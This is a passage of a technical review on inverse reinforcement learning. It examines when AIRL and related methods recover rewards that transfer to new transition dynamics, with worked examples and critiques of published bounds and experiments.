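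Real environments also differ greatly from these random matrices, because an agent can usually reach only nearby states in one step. If an agent steps left or right at random around a ring of 100 places, the smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is 0.002, far below 1. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou allow for obstacles by setting some transition probabilities to zero, but the rest remain random, and their theory covers only a limited number of affected states. In their maze simulations, the singular values moved further from 1 as the total width of the barriers increased.

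### Whether soft actor-critic prevents recovery

Both papers attribute poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL, having concluded that the environment is rarely the cause. They recommend PPO, which learns only from data collected by the current policy, over soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus of weight α.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer a proof that SAC cannot recover a disentangled reward. Their formula for the learned reward contains the usual shaping term plus

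γα E[log π(a′|s′)],

which depends on the policy and therefore on the original dynamics. The extra term appears because they use a Bellman equation with an entropy bonus for the learned reward and one without it for the true reward. They say that the proof of Theorem 5.1 uses the version without entropy. In fact Fu and colleagues use the entropy-regularised version for both rewards, and the extra term cancels.

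The formula does not describe an expert without an entropy bonus either. If such an expert has one best action in each state, it always chooses that action, so log π = log 1 = 0 and the extra term vanishes. But SAC never produces a deterministic policy from finite rewards, so the theorem's assumption that it does is false.

Using SAC with AIRL can count the entropy twice. AIRL's reward f − log π already includes an entropy bonus of weight 1, whichever algorithm maximises it. If SAC adds its own bonus with α = 0.2, the total weight is 1.2. In the two-door example, a learner trained on the correct f would then choose a with probability 0.82 instead of 0.86, and training could not converge to the expert's policy. Removing either bonus fixes this, so the problem is no reason to avoid SAC.

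Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue, as another reason, that algorithms that reuse old data must reweight it by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which adds variance to the updates. Standard SAC does not use such weights, because it draws the next action from the current policy whenever it updates its Q-function. Noisy updates could stop training from reaching its optimum, but they would not change which rewards are consistent with the expert's behaviour. PPO may still work better in practice, and experiments with mazes and simulated ants are the right way to test this.

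### What AIRL's discriminator can represent

Even when the demonstrations identify the reward, random transitions create a further obstacle for AIRL. AIRL's stated optimum requires that, on every transition,

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = log π_E(a|s).

The left side does not contain the action, so no g and h can satisfy the equation for two actions that both lead from s to s′ if the expert chooses one more often than the other. Gleave and Toyer make this point in a remark. In the counterexample, every transition can result from either action, so the left side would have to equal both log 0.545 = −0.61 and log 0.455 = −0.79.

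Fu and colleagues suggest that in random environments the left side can be viewed as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The average of r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) over the possible next states is indeed the advantage. But the discriminator is trained to fit each transition separately rather than to compare averages, and the best fit is a different function.

We can calculate the resulting error in the counterexample by assuming that the learner has exactly the expert's policy and the discriminator has its best possible fit. For each next state, the best value of the left side then lies between −0.61 and −0.79, weighted by how likely each action is to have led there. It is −0.70 when the next state is A or B, and −0.65 when it is C, which action 1 reaches more often, so γ(h(C) − h(A)) is about 0.049. The best value of the left side does not depend on the current state, so g and h can differ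 only by a constant. Therefore g makes C worth only 0.054 more than A, when the true difference is 1. A learner trained on this g would choose action 1 with probability 0.502 instead of 0.545. AIRL therefore does not stay at the expert's policy here, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation at each step.

Letting g depend on the action removes the obstacle, because g can then equal log π_E with h = 0. But this also allows arbitrary potential shaping again, so the learned reward is no longer safe to reuse. A better fix is to replace h(s′) with its expected value given the state and action. The function can then equal the advantage exactly, with g = r and h = V, and Cao and colleagues' condition determines whether this solution is unique up to constants. This fix requires a model of the dynamics, which AIRL was designed to do without.

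Fu and colleagues tested recovery in an environment with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. The reward was 1 for any action in state 0 and 0 elsewhere. They stored the reward and the shaping function as tables and computed the policies by soft value iteration, which solves for the optimal entropy-regularised policy. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to an additive constant. With a g that also depended on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew a new transition matrix and trained a new policy on each recovered reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while the other did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

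Theorem C.1 does not explain this success unless the transitions were deterministic. With random transition probabilities, the reward is almost always identifiable, because three action differences in each of 16 states give 48 equations for 15 unknown differences between rewards, and enough of those equations will be independent. However, the discriminator cannot represent its stated optimum if several actions lead to the same state. The size of the resulting error depends on how well the next state reveals the action. The error would be small if each action usually had one likely outcome, but it could be as large as in the counterexample if each action spread the agent widely over the 16 states. Fu and colleagues describe the transition matrices only as randomly drawn, and they show the recovered rewards as shaded grids without measuring the error. The experiment is therefore good evidence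 for making g state-only, but weak evidence that AIRL recovers rewards under random transitions in general.

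## How far a recovered reward carries to new dynamics

When Fu and colleagues retrained on their two recovered rewards under a new transition matrix, one reward gave an optimal policy and the other was almost useless. Many learned rewards will fall in between. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) therefore defines transferability by degree. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, the optimal policy for the learned reward achieves a return under the true reward that is within ε of the best possible. Both returns include the entropy bonus.

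In the two-door example, an agent trained on the shaped reward earns −3.39 instead of 3.39 once the doors are swapped. That reward is therefore ε-transferable to the swapped environment only if ε is at least 6.78.

### Several experts with one reward

One can observe experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics, instead of assuming a state-only reward as AIRL does. This also works for rewards that depend on actions. A change to the reward that is only shaping under one expert's dynamics is usually not shaping under another's, so observing a second expert can reveal it.

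Write r_a and r_b for the rewards of choosing a and b in S, and r_A and r_B for the rewards of leaving A and B. Both A and B lead back to S, so the expert's log-odds of choosing a over b are

r_a − r_b + 0.9 (r_A − r_B) = 1.8.

An expert facing swapped doors has log-odds of

r_a − r_b − 0.9 (r_A − r_B) = −1.8.

Adding the two equations gives r_a = r_b, and subtracting them gives r_A − r_B = 2, so the second expert rules out the shaped reward. The two experts still do not show how the reward of S compares with those of A and B. A third expert, in an environment where b keeps the agent in S, would determine this comparison.

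Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough in general, but they stated the condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a rank condition. With n states, each environment hides an n-dimensional space of reward changes, namely all functions of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Put a basis of the first space and a basis of the second side by side in one matrix. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

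rank [E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂] = 2n − 1,

where E copies v(s) to every action in state s, and P₁ and P₂ average v over the next states in each environment. The rank cannot be 2n, because both environments hide the addition of a constant. The two-door example has only four distinct state-action pairs, so its matrix has four distinct rows and cannot reach the required rank of 5.

When every state has several actions, the condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues drew random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions, and all 100 trials gave the required rank of 35. A 100-cell gridworld also met the condition when the two environments differed only in how often the agent moved at random. Two experts with different discount factors can even have the same dynamics, if those dynamics satisfy the condition for recovering a state-only reward from a single environment.

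Some environments never meet the condition, no matter how many experts one observes. Suppose that part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent and of the rest of the state. A bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to every policy's return, so no expert's behaviour can reveal it. For the same reason, the bonus is harmless in any new environment where the agent still cannot affect the weather. A reward can therefore transfer to a particular environment without being fully recovered.

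Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition for this weaker goal. The experts observed so far are enough for a given target environment if and only if observing another expert in that environment would reveal nothing new about the reward, which can again be checked by comparing matrix ranks. They tested the condition on a gridworld whose state includes a random wind direction. No number of experts could determine the reward, but four experts with different wind distributions were enough to train optimal policies under other wind distributions. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for full recovery, but the reward learned from two experts still transferred to a third environment with much larger productivity shocks.

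All these results assume that the experts' action probabilities are known exactly. Rolland and colleagues account for errors in the estimated dynamics by requiring the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed a multiple of the estimation error. They give no such condition for errors in the estimated policies.

### A nearly perfect fit with the wrong sign

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much harm small errors in the estimated policies can do. Their example has two states, here called Low and High, and two actions, "stay" and "go". The true reward is 0 in Low and 1 in High, the discount factor is 0.9, the entropy weight is 1, and the agent starts in either state with equal probability.

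In the first expert's environment, the agent moves to Low with probability 0.75 whatever action it takes. In the second expert's environment, this probability is 0.25, except that choosing "stay" in Low raises it by β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

Suppose the learned reward has the wrong sign, with −1 in High instead of +1. The first expert's actions have no effect, so it chooses each action half the time, which is optimal under either reward. With β = 0.1, the second expert chooses "go" in Low 52.4% of the time, while the optimal policy under the flipped reward would choose it 47.6% of the time. Under the flipped reward, this expert is only 0.013 below the optimum.

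In a third environment, "stay" keeps the agent in Low for certain, "go" takes it to High, and High is permanent. An agent trained on the flipped reward chooses "stay" 96% of the time. Its return is 11.39 and the best possible return is 16.20, so it loses 4.81. (The rule printed for this environment in the paper gives a loss of only about 1.1. The rule used here reproduces the paper's figure of 4.81, so the printed one is probably a misprint.)

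More demonstrations would eventually expose the error, but the number needed depends on β. With β = 0.1, the second expert must visit Low about 450 times before the difference between 52.4% and 47.6% reaches two standard errors. With β = 0.01, it takes about 49,000 visits.

Assuming a state-only reward does not help in this example. The true and flipped rewards are both state-only, and the second environment on its own satisfies the exact condition for recovering a state-only reward. AIRL's recovery guarantee is therefore just as fragile here.

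### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how close two environments are to leaving the same ambiguity in the recovered reward. A rank condition cannot measure this because it either holds or fails.

In this example, a reward consists of four numbers, one for each state-action pair. If we treat rewards that differ by a constant as the same point, the possible rewards fill a three-dimensional space. In each environment, the rewards that produce the same expert policy as the true reward form a line through it. Experts in two different environments give two lines that cross at the true reward.

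With finite data, each expert narrows the reward only to a tube around its line. If the lines cross at a wide angle, the two tubes overlap in a small region around the true reward, but if they are nearly parallel, the overlap is long and thin, and the learned reward can be anywhere in it. With β = 0.1, the lines cross at 3.8°. The flipped reward is 2 units from the true one, but it lies on the first expert's line and only 0.13 from the second's. It does so badly in the third environment because it is 1.51 from that environment's line.

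With more states, each environment hides a higher-dimensional subspace, so comparing two environments takes several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair that gave the first, and so on. The first angle is always zero, because every environment hides the constant. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. For the original and swapped doors, counting each forced move once, the angles are 0°, 0° and 84°. The second is zero because both environments hide the reward of S, and the 84° is the angle between the remaining hidden directions.

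Theorem 3.10 covers learning from two experts. Suppose that both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Then that reward is ε-transferable to all possible dynamics on the same states and actions, with

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The proof has three steps. First, a reward that nearly explains an expert lies within √(2ε̂/σ) of that expert's hidden subspace. Second, by trigonometry, a reward this close to both subspaces is within √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2) of the true reward, up to a constant. Third, the loss in any environment is at most that distance squared, divided by 2η.

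The constants σ and η depend on the entropy bonus and on how much time the agent spends in each state. The theorem requires every policy to spend at least a share ν_min of its discounted time in every state. It also requires a regulariser, such as entropy, that gives every action a positive probability, because otherwise σ would be zero and a good fit would not imply that the recovered reward is close to the true one.

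For more than two experts, the theorem uses only the pair with the largest second angle, which can discard information. In the two-door example, three experts together determine the reward, but θ₂ is zero for every pair, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

### How large the constants are

For Shannon entropy, the ordinary entropy used in this theory, the bound becomes

ε = ε̂ × 2H²D n k^(2+H) exp(2RH/τ) / (ν_min² τ sin²(θ₂/2)).

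Here H is the horizon 1/(1−γ), n and k are the numbers of states and actions, τ is the entropy weight, R is the largest possible reward, and D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards. Losses in the theorems are per step, meaning the total discounted loss multiplied by 1−γ.

The factor multiplying ε̂ is 1.3 × 10¹⁸ in an example with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, τ = 1, R = 1, D = 2, ν_min = 0.05 and environments that differ as much as possible (θ₂ = 90°). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm that reaches a given ε̂ with a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε̂². With their constants, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 per step with 95% probability would take about 10⁴¹ demonstrations from each expert.

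Most of this comes from a worst-case estimate of the expert's rarest action. The formula allows for an action that the expert takes about once in a trillion visits to a state, which would reveal almost nothing about that action's reward. In the example with the flipped reward, every action has a probability of at least 47%, and the actual loss at β = 0.1 is about 380 times ε̂, while the formula allows a factor of more than 10²⁰. Replacing Shannon entropy with Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness, removes the exponential dependence on the horizon, but the factor for the small case above is still 1.8 × 10¹². The theorem shows that the angle matters and in which direction, but it is not useful for planning how much data to collect.

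Theorem 3.11 is closer to the usual situation in AIRL, with an expert in only one environment. Its guarantee for new dynamics P depends on the largest principal angle θ_max between the old and new dynamics:

ε = (2/η) × max( 2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max ).

The second term does not shrink with more demonstrations. In the same small case, even a perfect fit guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 per step only when θ_max is below 0.14°. A simpler bound in the paper's appendix extends this to 1.4°, which is still a very small range. It is sure to include changes of 0.2 percentage points in one action's transition probabilities from one state, but swapping the doors gives an angle of 84°, far outside the range.

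The two theorems imply that experts should act in environments that differ as much as possible from each other, but that a reward recovered from one expert is safe only in environments that hardly differ from the original.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the first prediction on a windy 6 × 6 grid. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and each wind pushed the agent an extra step with probability β, which took four values from 0.01 to 1. Each expert provided between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations of 100 steps. For each of ten random rewards, they trained new policies on the learned reward in two unseen environments. One had a south wind, and the other had no wind but permuted the effects of the four actions.

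Stronger wind increased θ₂, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer to both new environments. The improvement was larger when the actions had new effects. More demonstrations also helped, but the method needed a lot of them. Even the smallest dataset contained 100,000 recorded actions per expert for a world of 36 cells. The method needed so many partly because the reward had a separate parameter for every state-action pair, and the paper suggests using fewer parameters.

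### Choosing where to query the expert

If some environments are much more informative than others, a learner can choose among them to reduce the number of demonstrations it needs. Villin and colleagues study a learner with a fixed, finite set of available dynamics. In each round, it picks one, observes one or more expert trajectories in it, and updates its estimate of the reward. This makes sense when expert time is scarce and the environment is easy to change, as in a robotics lab that can change the mass or friction of an object.

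The reward is assumed to be θ·φ(s,a), with known features φ and unknown weights θ. The information an environment P provides about θ is represented by a matrix H_P, the curvature of the optimal value as a function of θ. It measures how strongly the expert's policy under P would respond to a change in θ in each direction. If a direction is pure shaping under P, the curvature there is zero, and no number of demonstrations under P can identify θ in that direction. The learner sums these matrices over past rounds to get the accumulated information H_k.

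The information gain g_k(P) is the largest value, over all reward directions, of the information P would provide divided by the information the learner already has. Suppose the learner has accumulated information of 100 in one direction and 1 in the only other direction. An environment that provides 5 in the first and 0 in the second has a gain of 0.05. One that provides 1 and 0.5 has a gain of 0.5, so the learner should query the expert there, although it provides less information in total.

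The loss from transferring the learned reward to P is also at most g_k(P) times a factor that is the same for all environments. This is because errors in θ are largest in directions with little accumulated information, and they hurt performance under P only if P's optimal policy is sensitive to those directions. The environment where the learned reward might do worst is therefore also the one where another demonstration would help most.

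The algorithm has two phases because H_P depends on the unknown θ:

1. In the warm-up phase, the learner goes through the available environments in turn until it has enough information in every direction that they can reveal.
2. In the active phase, it estimates every environment's gain from its current θ and queries the expert where the gain is largest.

After n rounds with one demonstration each, the worst loss over the available environments is of order d*·d_U/n, ignoring logarithms, if the warm-up took at most half of the rounds. Here d_U is the number of reward directions that the available environments can jointly reveal, and d* is a related dimension that accounts for noise. The guarantee for the earlier algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shrinks only as 1/√n. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If a learner instead cycles through all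 environments throughout, this number replaces d_U in the guarantee, so choosing environments actively gives a better guarantee when there are more environments than reward directions.

For environments outside the available set, the guarantee has a second term, which more demonstrations cannot reduce. It grows with how sensitive the new environment's optimal policy is to reward directions that no available environment reveals. For instance, if only the original and swapped doors are available, the reward of S stays unknown, and the learner may choose badly in a new environment where the agent can stay in S. Reducing this term requires adding a different environment to the set.

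The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen ones. A set is "uniformly diverse" when rewards transfer poorly between any two of its environments, and "arbitrarily diverse" when some pairs are similar and others are not.

| Method | Loss × 100, uniformly diverse | Loss × 100, arbitrarily diverse |
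|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| All environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One policy imitating experts in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

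When the environments were all about equally informative, using several mattered much more than choosing among them. Active choice helped most in the arbitrarily diverse sets, where it concentrated on a few representative environments and the most isolated one. With a single environment, running the cloned policy unchanged beat retraining on the reward from IRL. Learning a reward therefore does not guarantee better transfer if the demonstrations leave too much of that reward undetermined. GAIL did worst, which is expected because its discriminator becomes uninformative when training succeeds.

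The saving of up to five times in demonstrations comes from a second experiment with 100 random mazes. Actively choosing mazes without a warm-up took 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The version with a warm-up matched the version without one only after about 60 demonstrations.

However, the guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up, and the warm-up must be much longer than the one used in the experiments. For episodes of ten steps, features of length at most 1 and an entropy weight of 1, the theorem's condition for ending the warm-up requires more than 100,000 demonstrations. In the experiments, Villin and colleagues spent a third of their budget on the warm-up. They acknowledge that their theory is conservative on this point, and suggest that the active rule may work without a warm-up because it already tends to start with environments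 that reveal new directions.

The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, an expert with an entropy bonus wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells have the same reward. This inference depends on the expert behaving as the model assumes, and a person in an unsolvable maze might instead search systematically or give up.

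### What separates these results from AIRL with neural networks

People usually run AIRL with one expert environment and a neural network for the reward. The guarantee of Villin and colleagues assumes that the right features are already known and that the true reward is linear in them. Knowing the features helps a great deal. In the investment model of Rolland and colleagues, two experts were not enough to determine an unrestricted reward, but they were enough to determine it exactly when the reward had to be a combination of three known features, such as sales and capital. A network has to learn its features from the same demonstrations, and the theorem provides no way to detect features that work only in the training environments. Villin and colleagues suggest treating the network's last hidden layer as the features and computing the information for the last layer only, but they have not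 tested this.

They also assume that the entropy weight (or temperature) is known. If the assumed weight is wrong by the same factor for every expert, the learned reward is off by that factor, and training the new policy with the same assumed weight cancels the error. The error does not cancel if some experts are more random than others. Suppose the expert with the swapped doors has an entropy weight of 2, so that its log-odds are −0.9 instead of −1.8. A learner that assumes a weight of 1 for both experts will estimate that A is worth 1.5 more than B, when the true difference is 2, and that choosing a is worth 0.45 more than choosing b, when the two choices are worth the same. Villin and colleagues, like Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, extend their guarantees to imperfect experts by adding an error term that does not shrink with more data.

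Both papers also assume finite sets of states and actions, and environments in which the learner can compute nearly optimal policies. Unlike AIRL, their methods must solve a reinforcement learning problem in every environment involved each time they update the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect their proofs to extend to continuous states and actions, but with more difficulty. Villin and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hao and colleagues that gives finite-sample guarantees for transfer from one environment to a given target if the demonstrations cover the states and actions that matter in the target. Even that result would not guarantee that AIRL's g transfers, because none of these analyses covers AIRL's discriminator, which may be unable to represent the correct reward when transitions are random.

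## What happens when expert and learner face different dynamics

The guarantees for reusing a reward assume that someone will train a new policy on it in the new environment, but often nobody does. An engineer may train a policy in a simulator and run it unchanged on a robot, in which case training ends before the dynamics change. An engineer may also train a learner on one robot with demonstrations from another. That learner can adapt to its own dynamics, but the behaviour it is trained to match comes from different ones.

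### Moving a finished policy

Let T be the old dynamics and T′ the new ones. Let d be the largest L1 distance, over all states and actions, between the next-state distributions under T and T′. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance. For example, moving 1% of the probability from one next state to another gives d = 0.02.

Fix any policy, and let V and V′ be its values under the old and new dynamics. The immediate rewards are the same, so the difference comes from the next step onwards:

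V(s) − V′(s) = γ E[Σ (T − T′) V(s′)] + γ E[V(s′) − V′(s′)],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the last average uses the new dynamics. If no reward exceeds R in size, no value exceeds R/(1−γ), and the first term is at most γdR/(1−γ). The second term is γ times the same difference one step later. The largest difference Δ therefore satisfies Δ ≤ γdR/(1−γ) + γΔ, which gives

lost return ≤ γ d R / (1−γ)².

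With γ = 0.95 and d = 0.02, the bound is 7.6R, and the maximum possible return is 20R. A change of one percentage point can therefore reduce the return by more than a third of the maximum. If rewards run from 0 to R instead of −R to R, the bound halves.

This can nearly happen. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on a ledge and −1 per step forever after it falls. In training, walking is safe and the return is 20. In the new environment, each step of walking carries a 1% risk of falling, and the return drops by 6.4 to 13.6.

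The derivation does not depend on how the policy was trained, so the bound is the same for GAIL, behavioural cloning and the expert's own policy. GAIL's better dependence on the horizon applies to errors in copying the expert, but even a perfect copy can lose this much when the dynamics change.

Matching occupancies also constrains the policy only in states the expert visits. An expert that never fell would not have shown the robot how to climb back onto the ledge, even if climbing back were possible. A GAIL learner may have fallen during training and learned to climb back, while a cloned policy has no chance to learn this. But the matching guarantee does not require the GAIL learner to be able to recover.

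Policies for simulated robots are similarly fragile. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, found that an expert policy for the four-legged ant performed poorly when gravity was halved. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, trained GAIL on Hopper at a single gravity setting and found that the policy worked only in a very narrow range around it.

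### When the expert's occupancies are out of reach

A learner that trains under its own dynamics can at least learn what its actions do. But GAIL trains it to match the expert's state-action occupancies, which determine the policy. To match them, the learner would have to choose actions exactly as the expert does, and under different dynamics the same choices usually lead to different states.

When the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's, the learner can still match the expert's occupancies exactly if the dynamics differ only for actions the expert never takes, or if the differences cancel when averaged over those occupancies. Otherwise no policy can match them, however much data the learner has. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) argues that any mismatch makes an exact match impossible, which is slightly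 too strong given these exceptions.

GAIL then finds the closest match available. In the two-door example, suppose the expert faces the original doors and the learner trains with them swapped. The learner would have to choose action a 86% of the time to match the expert's actions in S, but action b 86% of the time to match how often the expert is in A and B. With an ideal discriminator and no entropy bonus, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is smallest when the learner chooses action a 52% of the time. This gives a return of −0.22, compared with 3.39 if the learner matched only the expert's states.

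In this case the discriminator ends at 0.62 for choosing a and 0.21 for leaving B, instead of ½. So if a discriminator can still separate learner from expert after long training, the cause may be either mismatched dynamics or unfinished training. In AIRL the failure also affects the reward, because f equals log π_E only if the learner matches the expert.

Matching states alone is easier, but it can still be impossible. If the expert's ledge is safe and the learner's carries a 1% risk of falling at each step, the learner cannot stay up as long as the expert. Viano and colleagues give a test for whether some policy reproduces a given set of state occupancies. They write the requirements as linear equations in the learner's action probabilities and compare matrix ranks to check whether the equations have a solution.

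The test is necessary but not sufficient, because it allows negative probabilities. On the learner's ledge, walking with probability 1.01 and jumping off with probability −0.01 solves the equations. Viano and colleagues also offer a simpler sufficient condition, that the matrix of coefficients has full rank. This can never hold, because next-state probabilities always sum to one, which makes one of the equations redundant. In a small environment with known dynamics, a linear program that requires non-negative probabilities gives the exact answer.

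A target the learner cannot reach may still be harmless. When the expert never falls, the learner comes closest to matching it by walking all the time, which is also the learner's own best policy.

### What a perfect match can cost

Viano and colleagues bound the performance a learner loses to mismatched dynamics when it can match the expert's states exactly. Their learner receives the expert's state occupancies and finds the most random policy that reproduces them under its own dynamics. They measure the loss against the same learner given demonstrations from an expert in the learner's own environment. The bound assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the expert has no entropy bonus.

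The proof is short. A learner that matches the expert's states earns exactly what the expert earned. With demonstrations from its own environment, it would earn the best return possible there. The gap between the two is therefore the difference between the best returns in the two environments, and

gap ≤ γ d R / (1−γ)²,

the same expression as for a finished policy.

Suppose the expert is on the risky ledge and the learner is on the safe one, and either can choose to jump off. The expert falls in 1% of its steps, however carefully it walks. The learner never falls by accident, so to match the expert it has to jump off deliberately in 1% of its steps, which earns it 13.6 instead of 20.

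Viano and colleagues call their bound tight and support this with an example in which the agent takes a single risky step and then stays in a good or bad state forever. The gap in that example is γd/(1−γ), or 0.38 with the numbers above, which is a twentieth of the bound. The example therefore confirms the bound's dependence on d but not on the horizon. The ledge example confirms both because the risk recurs at every step. Its gap of 6.4 is close to the bound of 7.6, and the two agree more closely as d shrinks.

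For an expert with an entropy bonus, as in AIRL's theory, the bound has an extra term that grows with √d/(1−γ)³. With four actions, R = 1 and the same γ and d, this term is about 3,400, but returns can differ by at most 40, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for such an expert.

### Training with an opponent

If the expert sometimes fell because of its environment, the learner should not take responsibility for those falls. Viano and colleagues' robust algorithm attributes them to an opponent, which takes over the learner's controls with probability 1 − α at each step. Training repeats three steps:

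1. Compute the state occupancies that learner and opponent produce together in the learner's environment.
2. Raise the learned reward of states they visit less often than the expert, and lower it for states they visit more often.
3. Find the policies that solve the resulting game, in which the learner maximises the learned reward plus an entropy bonus and the opponent minimises the same total.

After training, the learner acts without the opponent. In the ledge example, α = 0.99 is the right setting. The opponent jumps off whenever it has control, which is 1% of the time, so the pair matches the expert if the learner always walks. Acting alone, that learner earns the full 20.

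Viano and colleagues prove the same result for their own example, where the gap vanishes at α = 1 − d/2. Their general guarantee does not show an improvement, because it adds 2(1−α)R/(1−γ)² to the earlier bound. The extra term arises because the learner trained with an opponent and now acts without one. With α = 0.99, the total is 15.6R, about twice the bound for the ordinary method. They also derive a bound for cases where an exact match is impossible. This bound can favour the robust method, but it depends on the distance between the expert's policy and the final learner's, which is unknown before training.

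The opponent can also choose only from the learner's own actions. If the learner's ledge had a railing that no action led over, the opponent could not reproduce the expert's falls. The method therefore suits cases where the difference between the two environments resembles an occasional wrong action, such as slippery ground.

The main experiments test almost exactly this kind of difference. Viano and colleagues used four gridworlds with different rewards and a fifth whose reward depended on the distance to coloured objects. Each move either went in the intended direction or, with some probability, took the agent to a random cell. This probability ranged from 0 to 20% for the expert and from 0 to 10% for the learner. They tried α between 0.8 and 0.95.

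The ordinary method did steadily worse as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's. With 5% noise in the learner's environment, the robust method with α = 0.95 held up until the expert's noise passed 10%, and with α = 0.9 until it passed 15%. So the opponent protected against mismatches roughly up to its own strength. When the mismatch was smaller, a stronger opponent slightly lowered the return.

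When the expert's environment was less noisy than the learner's, performance was generally stable with or without a moderate opponent. The ledge example suggests that this is because trying to match an expert that rarely fails still pushes the learner towards good states. The bound is the same whichever environment is noisier. It is also uninformative here, because in the gridworlds, with γ = 0.99, a five-point difference in noise gives a bound of more than 900R on the performance gap, while the largest possible gap is 200R.

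For the main comparison, Viano and colleagues report the value of α that performed best. Without access to the true reward, someone would have to choose α from an estimate of the expert's dynamics. A version for continuous states also outperformed its ordinary counterpart in a two-dimensional world where the environment sometimes pushed the agent towards a low-reward area regardless of its action. None of the experiments used GAIL or AIRL.

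### Matching states instead of actions

The two-door example suggests the simpler remedy of removing actions from GAIL's discriminator so that it compares only states. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes matching state distributions as the usual approach when expert and learner have different dynamics.

A related method, GAIfO, gives the discriminator pairs of successive states, which are harder to match than individual states. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) points out that the learner may have no action that produces the expert's next state. For example, a slow robot can visit the same places as a fast one but can't cover the same distance in one step.

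Gangwani and Peng try to give the learner a target it can reach by having it imitate its own trajectories, which are all possible under its dynamics. Their method, I2L, stores five of these trajectories. A separate network scores each new trajectory by how closely its states resemble the expert's, and the new trajectory replaces the lowest-scoring stored one if its score is higher. AIRL then trains the policy to imitate the stored trajectories, whose actions are known.

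What they prove is much weaker than what they measure. For any function f that changes by at most L per unit of distance,

E_expert[f] ≥ E_stored[f] − L × W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. This holds for any two distributions and involves neither dynamics nor returns. The inequality also concerns states and actions together, while the algorithm compares states alone because it has no expert actions. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, likewise note that I2L has no theoretical guarantee that its reward transfers.

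The experiments gave each method one demonstration of 1,000 states, recorded under normal conditions. The learner then trained and was tested with half the gravity, twice the body density or three times the joint friction. The scores for gravity were:

| Task | GAIfO, same gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, same gravity | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
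| Walker2d | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

I2L lost less on three of the four tasks, although it still lost half its score on the ant. Removing actions from the discriminator was not enough by itself. On HalfCheetah with doubled density, GAIL with a state-only discriminator fell from 5,974 to 923, while I2L fell from 5,240 to 3,975. Some of these losses may be unavoidable, since a heavier robot may be unable to run as fast. GAIL and AIRL given the expert's actions generally did worse than I2L, as expected if those actions no longer have the same effects.

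State matching does not solve the ledge problem, because a learner that matches the states of an expert who kept falling will still jump off. State matching also ignores any part of the true reward that depends on actions, such as a penalty for energy use.

### Training under several dynamics

If the dynamics the learner will eventually face are uncertain but an engineer can simulate a range of them, the learner can train in several simulated environments at once. RIME, a method by Chae and colleagues, requires an expert in each of these environments. For each pairing of environment and expert, a discriminator compares the learner's behaviour in that environment with that expert's demonstrations. At each state and action, the learner's reward comes from the expert it resembles least.

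Chae and colleagues prove two theorems about this objective. The first expresses an average divergence between the learner's policy and the experts' policies in terms of discriminators. The second shows that the weights on different experts do not affect the best discriminator. Neither theorem bounds the learner's return, even in its training environments.

RIME also departs from the first theorem. The theorem depends on what each expert would do in the states the learner visits, but the demonstrations cover only the states the experts visited. Correcting for this requires the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's, which RIME sets to 1. Chae and colleagues report that estimating the ratio instead made almost no difference on most tasks.

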